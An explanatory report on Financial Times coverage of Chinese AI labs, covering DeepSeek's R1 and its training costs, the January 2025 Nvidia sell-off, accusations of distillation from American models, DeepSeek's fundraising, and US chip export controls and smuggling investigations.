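# The Financial Times on Chinese AI Labs and the DeepSeek Shock

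## Background: DeepSeek's models and the reporters who cover Chinese AI

The Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper, is one of the main English-language sources on Chinese artificial intelligence companies. The best known of them is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou firm that released the language model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia, the American maker of most advanced AI chips, lost a record amount of market value because of alarm about the model. FT reporters have written about how DeepSeek and its rivals get their chips, what they spend and whom they hire.

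These questions also matter for policy. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and judging whether the restrictions work requires knowing how many chips Chinese laboratories have and what they can build with them. The laboratories publish little on the subject, so people debating chip policy rely partly on the press. The FT charges for access, but its findings also reach readers through licensed republication and other outlets. For example, Fortune (2025) relied on the FT for its account of the early Nvidia chip purchases by DeepSeek's founder when it profiled him on the day of the market fall.

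### The reporters and their sources

Eleanor Olcott is the FT's China technology correspondent, based in Beijing. She was previously a China policy analyst at the research firm TS Lombard, according to her World Economic Forum profile. Zijing Wu runs the Hong Kong bureau and covers Asian technology. She returned to journalism after ten years of investing in Chinese start-ups, according to The Marketing Society, which presumably helps her find investors who will talk. Ryan McMorrow also covers Chinese technology, from start-ups to the largest groups. On the American side, Demetri Sevastopulo covers security policy between Washington and Beijing, while Tim Bradshaw and colleagues cover chips and Silicon Valley. Many stories need reporting from both China and the US. For example, Olcott wrote an article in Beijing in October 2024 about the cost of Chinese models, and Cristina Criddle contributed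 from San Francisco.

Much of this work relies on anonymous sources. For a long September 2024 article on Chinese venture capital, Olcott and Wang Xueqiao spoke to 11 executives at investment firms, along with academics and entrepreneurs. Most of them asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to speak for their investors.

The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) generally requires at least two sources for a story with contentious allegations. Only the editor of the day can approve an exception, and must do so before publication. Reporters must describe an anonymous source as precisely as they can without exposing the person. An FT spokeswoman, Joanna Manning-Cooper, once told Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, that reporters must also put any allegation to the company concerned and print its answer, even if it is "no comment".

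For example, in a November 2024 article about Chinese companies hiring in California, Olcott (2024) reported that Alibaba had approached engineers and researchers who had worked at OpenAI and the largest US technology groups, "according to three people familiar with the matter". Two people told her that an Alibaba recruiter had written to American tech workers about a plan to spin off the Californian team as a separate company. Alibaba did not respond to her request for comment, nor did Meituan or ByteDance, which the article also covers.

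Readers can infer from the phrase that three people gave the FT the same account and that the company had a chance to dispute it. They can't tell how the three people knew. The sources may have worked on the project, or they may be engineers contacted by a recruiter, who would know what the recruiter promised but not what Alibaba's management had decided. All three may also have heard it from the same colleague. Readers also can't tell whether Olcott saw any documents, and a company's silence doesn't confirm the account.

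Some descriptions of sources are more useful. In a May 2024 article, the FT attributed the valuation of Zhipu AI, a start-up from Tsinghua University, to "two of its investors". Investors know the price they paid, but they also gain when others believe the company is worth a lot. Identifying them as investors lets readers take that into account, which "familiar with the matter" would not.

### What the FT reported before January 2025

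That May 2024 article, which The Irish Times (2024) republished under licence, surveyed the Chinese start-ups trying to rival ChatGPT. The data provider IT Juzi had counted 262 of them. The FT named four leaders, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and 01.ai, each valued at between $1.2bn and $2.5bn. It did not mention DeepSeek, but it measured the field mostly by fundraising, where a laboratory funded by a hedge fund would hardly have shown up. Its list of contenders has otherwise held up fairly well. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was at times worth more than HK$1tn in the summer of 2026, until the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model sent Z.ai's shares down 40% in two days, as Fortune (2026) reported.

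Sources in the May article disagreed about whether Chinese companies had enough chips. An employee who negotiated cloud-computing contracts for one start-up said Chinese cloud companies had enough Nvidia processors, bought before the American ban, for the current round of models. Two employees of other start-ups said they were choosing products that needed less computing power. They also said the shortage was a key reason many Chinese companies built on free American models such as Meta's Llama. An investor expressed the common view of the time, that "Chinese companies are not good at fundamental tech itself" but follow American trends quickly and engineer well.

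In September 2024 McMorrow and Olcott used prices to gauge the supply of chips in China, in a report that the blogger Low (2024) partly reposted in *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US*. Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 processors, against about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The reporters took the low price as a sign that chips were plentiful and that a black market was getting around the controls. This evidence is indirect, since weak demand can also lower prices, but anyone could check it without trusting an unnamed source.

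Olcott's October 2024 article on costs came closest to anticipating what followed. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had cut their prices for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) by more than 90%. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China who founded 01.ai, told her that his new Yi-Lightning model cost 14 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), against $4.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. He put the cost of its main training run at $3m, which is less than the DeepSeek figure that startled investors three months later. The article also named DeepSeek as a company cutting prices by similar means. FT readers therefore had the essentials of the cheap-model story in October, though people were not yet comparing a cheap Chinese model with OpenAI's best.

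The article was weaker on the technology. It described a "model-of-expert" design, usually called mixture of experts, as a combination of neural networks that each learn from the data of a particular industry. In DeepSeek's version, the experts are small sub-networks inside the layers of a single model, and nobody assigns them to industries. For each token, a gate scores the experts and activates only the few that score highest, so the model can be very large while the computation for each token stays small.

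### From a hedge fund to R1

Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 and used AI to predict market movements. In 2021 he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips for a side project, and in 2023 he launched DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves, Liang said he had set up a new company for large models because they had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer's mature business paid for long-term research without pressure for quick returns, an advantage that Caixin Global (2025) described for trading firms in general. A link post on the newsletter site Ben's Bites carries the summary of an FT article on how High-Flyer developed DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, at lower cost than its rivals.

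DeepSeek started with a stock of 10,000 A100 chips, according to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had been the export controls on advanced chips, never funding.

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chipmaking tools and stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI processors, the A100 and the newer H100, to Chinese customers. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market whose slower links between chips kept it within the rules. Washington restricted the H800 as well in October 2023 (Caixin Global, 2025), but chips that had already reached China stayed there. Olcott pointed out in her article on hiring in California that US-based companies under Chinese ownership could still use the best Nvidia chips in American data centres.

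DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek's engineers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips, and much of the report covers ways to get more out of those chips. The engineers did many calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory. They also scheduled the work so that the processors kept computing while data moved between them, which matters most when the links between chips are slow.

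R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that its makers trained it to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters, run them and modify them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on it, starts from the base version of V3 and first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether the final result was right and whether the answer had the required format, and gave it a reward r. The training method then compared each answer with the others in its group:

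advantage = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, ignoring any reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write the right answers and less likely to write the wrong ones. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training and it began to recheck its own steps, though nobody had shown it how to reason. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

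R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To fix this, the team began R1's training with several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning of this kind and ordinary training on selected answers. OpenAI soon alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation.

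### What the $5.6m covers

The best-known number about DeepSeek comes from the V3 report, and so predates R1 by almost a month. It is a simple product. The engineers counted 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip running for one hour, and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

In September 2025, Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. It included a similar set of figures for R1, the first the company had given for that model, according to CTV News.

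| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328m |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238m |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202m |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082m |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870m |

Some headlines in September 2025 put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. That figure is the sum of the last three stages of training, which turned an existing model into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that this was in addition to the roughly $6m spent on the base model.

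The chip-hours look sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the size of the model and its training data that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so it cannot expose a false description, but it does show that the claim doesn't require extraordinary efficiency. The price per chip-hour is less certain, because DeepSeek's engineers refer to the cluster as their own, and the $2 is therefore a proxy for what the company paid to buy and run its chips. At $3 an hour the V3 figure would be $8.4m, which is still small by the standards of the American laboratories.

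The costs that the sum leaves out create a larger gap. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in the V3 report that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also omits salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. V3's final tuning used the outputs of an R1-series model, and the sum does not include the cost of making that model. According to the R1 paper, the team first tried its methods on a smaller model with A100 chips, and the H800 hours do not include that work.

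The $5.6m is therefore the cost of repeating one successful run for someone who already has the chips and knows what to do. DeepSeek has not published what it spent to reach that point. Outside estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

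## The January 2025 market fall and the charge that DeepSeek copied OpenAI

The $5.6m figure had been public for a month when US technology shares fell on Monday 27 January 2025. The FT had profiled DeepSeek the previous Friday in *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). In the profile, one of Liang's business partners remembered meeting "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who planned to build a cluster of 10,000 chips. According to the extract in Kowatek's *China's DeepSeek upends AI world overnight*, Liang could say little about the plan except that it would be "a game changer", and the partner did not take him seriously.

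The basic facts were therefore public before the weekend, but investors had not acted on them. The popularity of DeepSeek's app probably prompted them to act. The chatbot displaced ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to *The global AI race* (The Irish Times, 2025), a republished FT feature.

### Three figures for one day's losses

Reports put the day's losses at anything from almost $600bn to $1tn. The figures are compatible, because they count different companies at different times.

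| Loss in market value | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $600bn | Nvidia alone | Close of trading, 27 January |
| Almost $750bn | Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Before the US market opened that day |
| $1tn | The wider market | The whole day |

All three figures include Nvidia's loss, so they can't be added together. Nvidia had been worth roughly $3.5tn before its shares fell 17%, the largest one-day loss of market value any company had suffered.

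The $750bn figure comes from Lex, the FT's commentary on companies and markets, whose column on the fall is available as FT中文网's *DeepSeek changes rules of AI’s great game*. The columnist wrote before New York opened, using prices from early trades, when few people are buying and selling. Those prices did not hold for all five companies, and Meta's shares ended the day higher. The $1tn figure is even less precise. FT journalists later used it for the whole stock market, while Zimbabwe Independent's *Chinese firms ‘distilling’ US AI models to create rival products, warns OpenAI* applies it only to AI-linked US technology shares.

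### Would cheaper models mean fewer chips?

DeepSeek had trained a model close to OpenAI's best on 2,048 weakened chips and, apparently, for a few million dollars. Investors reasoned that if other laboratories copied its methods, they would need fewer chips for each model. The largest American technology groups were planning almost $300bn of capital spending for 2025, according to estimates in the Lex column, and might then cut this spending. Nvidia would sell them fewer chips, probably at lower prices. A share price reflects the profits investors expect for years ahead, so it can fall long before any customer cancels an order.

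The FT's market report also raised a worry about software. According to the part of the report reposted in Kowatek's *Why the markets are freaking out about Chinese AI newcomer DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's engineers got more out of their chips by writing code without Cuda, the Nvidia platform that most AI developers depend on. Stephen Yiu, chief investment officer of the fund Blue Whale Growth, told the FT that DeepSeek had "leveled the playing field". His fund had reduced its holdings in the big American technology companies a month earlier.

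The Cuda point was weaker than it sounded. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in the V3 report that they had used custom instructions in PTX, a lower-level language that Nvidia designed for its chips. PTX code is harder than Cuda code to move to a competitor's hardware, so using it did little to reduce DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia.

The cost figure was also a weak basis for conclusions because it covered only one training run. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that week that V3 was not as cheap as people thought and did not fundamentally change the economics of language models, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*. As a competitor, Amodei had an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's own report supports him on the cost.

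Even if the savings were as large as investors thought, fewer chips per model need not mean fewer chips in total. The Lex columnist made part of this argument on the day of the fall. Most businesses want a model that is reliable and good enough, and cheaper reasoning models could put AI agents within reach of many more of them. Whether Nvidia gains or loses then depends on how much more AI people use:

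spending on computing = amount of AI work × computing cost per unit of work

If the cost per unit of AI falls to a tenth, total spending halves if people use five times as much and doubles if they use twenty times as much. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's consumption of coal.

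Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5bn for its 2025 financial year, which ended on 26 January, the day before the fall. It reported $215.9bn for the next year, an increase of 65%, so the prediction that cheap models would soon shrink its sales was wrong.

That doesn't prove the opposite argument, because American companies kept building larger models and data centres for reasons that had little to do with DeepSeek, and sales might have grown as fast without R1. R1 was also part of a trend that increased demand for chips, since reasoning models write out long intermediate steps and so need more computing for each answer.

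DeepSeek's own spending fits the demand argument better than the investors'. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* that the company spent 11bn yuan (about $1.6bn) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. That is nearly 300 times the $5.6m, although the larger sum covers everything the company was building. Meanwhile, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15m to about 19m yuan, more than five times the price in most other countries. Export controls explain much of that gap, but buyers would not pay such prices if efficient methods had made the chips unnecessary.

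### What OpenAI told the FT

On Wednesday 29 January, the FT published a different explanation for DeepSeek's low costs: that the company had learned from OpenAI's models. investingLive's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025) credited the FT with the scoop.

The alleged method, distillation, is simple in outline. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and keeps the answers. Training then adjusts a weaker model, the student, to make those answers more probable. For each answer the developer minimises

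loss = −Σ log p(next token | question, earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss is smallest when the student predicts the teacher's answers well. The developer never needs the teacher's parameters, only its text, and saves much of the work of finding good answers in the first place.

Developers routinely train one model on another's answers, using their own models or with permission. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes smaller models that the company made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The FT noted that the practice was common in the industry, according to AIN.UA's *OpenAI accuses China's DeepSeek of using its models for training* (2025). OpenAI objected because its terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models.

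OpenAI's accusation was firmer in some versions than in others. Its public statement that Wednesday was about Chinese companies in general and did not name DeepSeek, according to the Zimbabwe Independent. A spokesperson went further in a statement printed in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), saying that OpenAI was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". The FT's text, as excerpted in Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025), referred to "some evidence" of distillation, which OpenAI "suspects to be from DeepSeek". The headline, "OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model to train competitor", left out both qualifications.

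The headline is defensible because it attributes the claim to OpenAI. But evidence that somebody distilled a model, plus a suspicion that it was DeepSeek, is weaker than evidence that DeepSeek did it, and many people saw only the headline. Officials also made the stronger claim. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that OpenAI had evidence against DeepSeek. In Semafor's account, Sacks called intellectual property theft "possible" and offered no further evidence.

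OpenAI declined to give the FT any details. Bloomberg was more specific, according to a summary by DatacenterDynamics. It reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. The timing fits the release of V3. However, Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and neither company published the records. Even complete records would show only what the accounts received. An outsider would need DeepSeek's training data, which DeepSeek has not released, to learn whether the text went into a model.

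DeepSeek gave its fullest answer to the charge in September 2025, when Nature published the revised R1 paper. According to Scientific American, the researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. That text could explain a resemblance to ChatGPT without deliberate copying, though it doesn't rule out copying.

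Distillation would explain only part of what DeepSeek achieved. OpenAI concealed the full reasoning of o1, its reasoning model at the time, so a customer could collect its answers but not the steps that led to them. R1-Zero improved at mathematics through training in which a program rewarded correct results. OpenAI's outputs could have made that training easier by improving the base model.

Critics also objected that OpenAI was in a poor position to complain. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* mocked OpenAI, which had trained on other people's work without permission or payment, for complaining when someone did the same to it. This objection weakens the description of DeepSeek's alleged use of OpenAI's outputs as theft, especially since American AI companies argue in court that training on other people's copyrighted material can be lawful. It doesn't bear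 on whether DeepSeek used those outputs, or refute OpenAI's narrower complaint that a customer broke a contract.

### The accusations in 2026

Anthropic made a similar charge in February 2026 against the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It reported that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026). Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total and by far the fewest of the three. That number is not negligible, because DeepSeek had used only about 800,000 examples in the main tuning stage of R1.

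OpenAI renewed its own accusation at about the same time, telling the House select committee on China that people connected with DeepSeek were collecting outputs from OpenAI's models to train their own. The new claims were more specific than those of January 2025, but they still came from companies that compete with the accused and hold the only copies of the records.

The White House adopted the charge on 23 April in a memo on foreign distillation campaigns, signed by Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. The FT was first to report the memo. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, it treated the campaigns as a threat to national security and existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate. 虎嗅网 explained that a trade-secrets case is difficult partly because it requires proof that particular outputs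 produced a competitor's capabilities. OpenAI's published claims about DeepSeek did not include such proof.

In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sanctions were possible, as was a place on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems. Chinese state media objected to the threat, including China Daily in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

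Congress has moved more slowly than the officials' language suggests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 22 April, the day before the Kratsios memo, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, the secretary of state would identify foreign organisations that extract the capabilities of closed American models and publish a list of them. Listed organisations could face blocking sanctions and placement on the Entity List, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill.

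Critics of the bill said that it relies too heavily on violations of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They wanted the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also asked the government to publish a summary of the evidence for every accusation, because the list could otherwise rest on what AI companies disclose about their own competitors. OpenAI, for example, said it had "some evidence" against DeepSeek but did not explain it, so a sanction on that basis would have left DeepSeek with nothing specific to rebut.

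The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A milder proposal from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance for AI companies. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack. The administration had not carried out its threat by mid-October either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation.

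The American laboratories' defences may have had more effect. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that person is right, at least one leading Chinese laboratory had come to depend on the outputs of American models. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, so the safeguards had not stopped its work.

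### DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek refused outside investment for more than two years after its launch. According to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, Liang had been short of chips, not money, but by 2026 the company needed more money to get them, and rising computing costs had forced it to reconsider.

The FT reported on 14 July that DeepSeek had begun preliminary talks about a second funding round, about a month after closing its first. According to the FT figures relayed in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek considers new fundraising after first round, FT reports* (2026), the first round raised about $7bn at a valuation of $52bn, including the new money, and the second would value the company at about $71bn before any new investment. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

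The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave details of the completed second round in October. DeepSeek had raised 105.5bn yuan ($15.8bn) from nearly 30 investors, and 钛媒体 put its valuation at 615.5bn yuan. If that includes the new money, the company was worth 510bn yuan (about $76bn) before the round. The FT's July figure was therefore close, even though the talks had barely started then. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round before it closed, partly because Nvidia chips had become more expensive and partly to have reserves in case the AI boom ended.

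State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The battery maker CATL and the internet group Tencent were the largest investors. Liang had taken care to keep control. In the first round, investors put their money into an entity he held, gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years, 钛媒体 reported. The exception was the national AI fund, whose 1bn yuan accounts for roughly the whole 2% of state money in that round, so the state was apparently the only investor not bound by Liang's terms.

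DeepSeek has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). In July the company planned to file at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and to list during 2027, according to foreign reports relayed in 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). The exchange does not require AI companies of this kind to be profitable, but a prospectus would have to include audited accounts. Outsiders could then compare DeepSeek's spending with the estimates they have made since V3.

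## Chips: smuggling, Chinese bans and the delayed DeepSeek model

DeepSeek's new investors can pay for many chips, but the US and Chinese governments decide which ones the company may buy. Both governments have changed their policies since January 2025.

### The rules since January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April the administration had restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. It reversed that restriction in July, as Singh noted in the Reuters report *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*.

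President Trump went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200, a far stronger chip that is one generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line. In return, the government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The H200 is made in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first passed through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026).

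Beijing then kept most of the chips out. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US export control agency, telling Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far. In August China approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

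Reuters reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. But Nvidia reported only $2.4bn of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would pay for 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have booked the rest as sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

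Two days later a new American rule took effect that covers renting chips as well as buying them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For an H200 working with 8-bit numbers, that gives:

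1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 had the same computing speed per chip, so a foreign data centre renting out that many would reach almost three times the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

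### The billion-dollar smuggling investigation

The FT reported on 24 July 2025 that at least $1bn of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. From May, distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui had sold B200s to companies supplying data centres for Chinese AI groups. The B200 is a top Nvidia chip that was never legal to export to China. The distributors also sold H100s and H200s. The FT published pictures of server racks that sellers had advertised on Chinese social media, in boxes with Supermicro and ASUS logos. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, both manufacturers denied knowing how their products got there, and the FT did not allege that they were involved.

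Contracts are better evidence than unnamed sources alone because they record prices and quantities. But a contract proves only that two parties agreed on a sale, so delivery needs separate proof. The $1bn figure was also an estimate. The contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" that amount, according to the wording quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year*.

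The smuggling did come after Washington tightened its controls in April, as many headlines said, but the April change applied to the H20. Losing that chip may have pushed some buyers to the black market, though they would have had reason to want the much faster B200 anyway.

Nvidia told the FT that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It added that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because Nvidia serviced only authorised products. The second statement is about whether smuggling pays, and the buyers evidently thought it did. The FT's article, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, said there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the trade or knew of it.

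In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160m of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). That is equal to about a sixth of the FT's $1bn total, from a single network, which makes the total more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

A much larger case followed in autumn 2026, concerning Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had become one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. The FT interviewed more than a dozen people and examined hundreds of corporate filings to trace a network around Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network*, the network relied on companies with a legal right to buy Nvidia chips, customers abroad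 that Nvidia had vetted and accepted, and smugglers who secretly moved chips and payments. The FT and the New York Times between them also linked the network to an alleged figure in the Prince Group, which is accused of organised crime in Cambodia, and to suppliers of China's military, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alice Huang chip network*.

US officials allege that the network diverted about 240,000 chips worth $7.5bn, an average of $31,250 each. At that price, the $1bn in the FT's first investigation would have bought 32,000 chips. Black-market buyers pay more, so the real number was probably lower. Even at double the price, $1bn would buy 16,000 chips, nearly eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

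Megaspeed says that its business is legitimate and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Washington put the company on the Entity List on 23 November, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), an Australian explainer republished by ChinaTechNews. Nobody had reported charges against her by then, and the number of chips that reached China was still uncertain. Within days, Blackwell chips, including a GB300 NVL72 rack, turned up in a Chinese data centre linked to her, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The rack holds 72 liquid-cooled chips and is among the hardest Nvidia products to install and run, so somebody apparently believed they could manage without Nvidia's support.

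The case also made Nvidia's denials less credible. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned on 12 November after confirming an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and returned on the day of the Entity List decision. On 1 December he told House lawmakers of his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no US law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). He had once been certain that nobody was diverting his company's chips to China. In nearly 12 hours of questioning, he mostly answered that he did not recall or did not know (CBS News, 2026, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).

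The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The phrase has legal weight because US export rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. The main question for Congress is now what Nvidia knew, about which the FT had found no evidence in 2025.

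### DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei chips

Smuggling matters less if Chinese chips can do the same work. On 14 August 2025 the FT reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The paper's unnamed sources said Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after it released R1. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The FT said the chip problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch, and that slow data labelling also contributed.

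People in the industry told the FT that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, had slower links between them and came with worse software. All three weaknesses do more damage in training than in inference. In a training run, each chip processes part of a batch of text and works out how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange these results, update the model together and start on the next batch. One failed chip can therefore stop the whole cluster:

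average time between interruptions = average time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

A cluster of 2,048 chips stops about every 21 hours if each chip fails once in five years, and about every two hours if each fails once in six months. Engineers save copies of the model during training, but with each stop they still lose the work done since the last copy, plus the time it takes to restart. In inference, a small group of chips can answer a request on its own, so a failure interrupts only the requests that group is handling.

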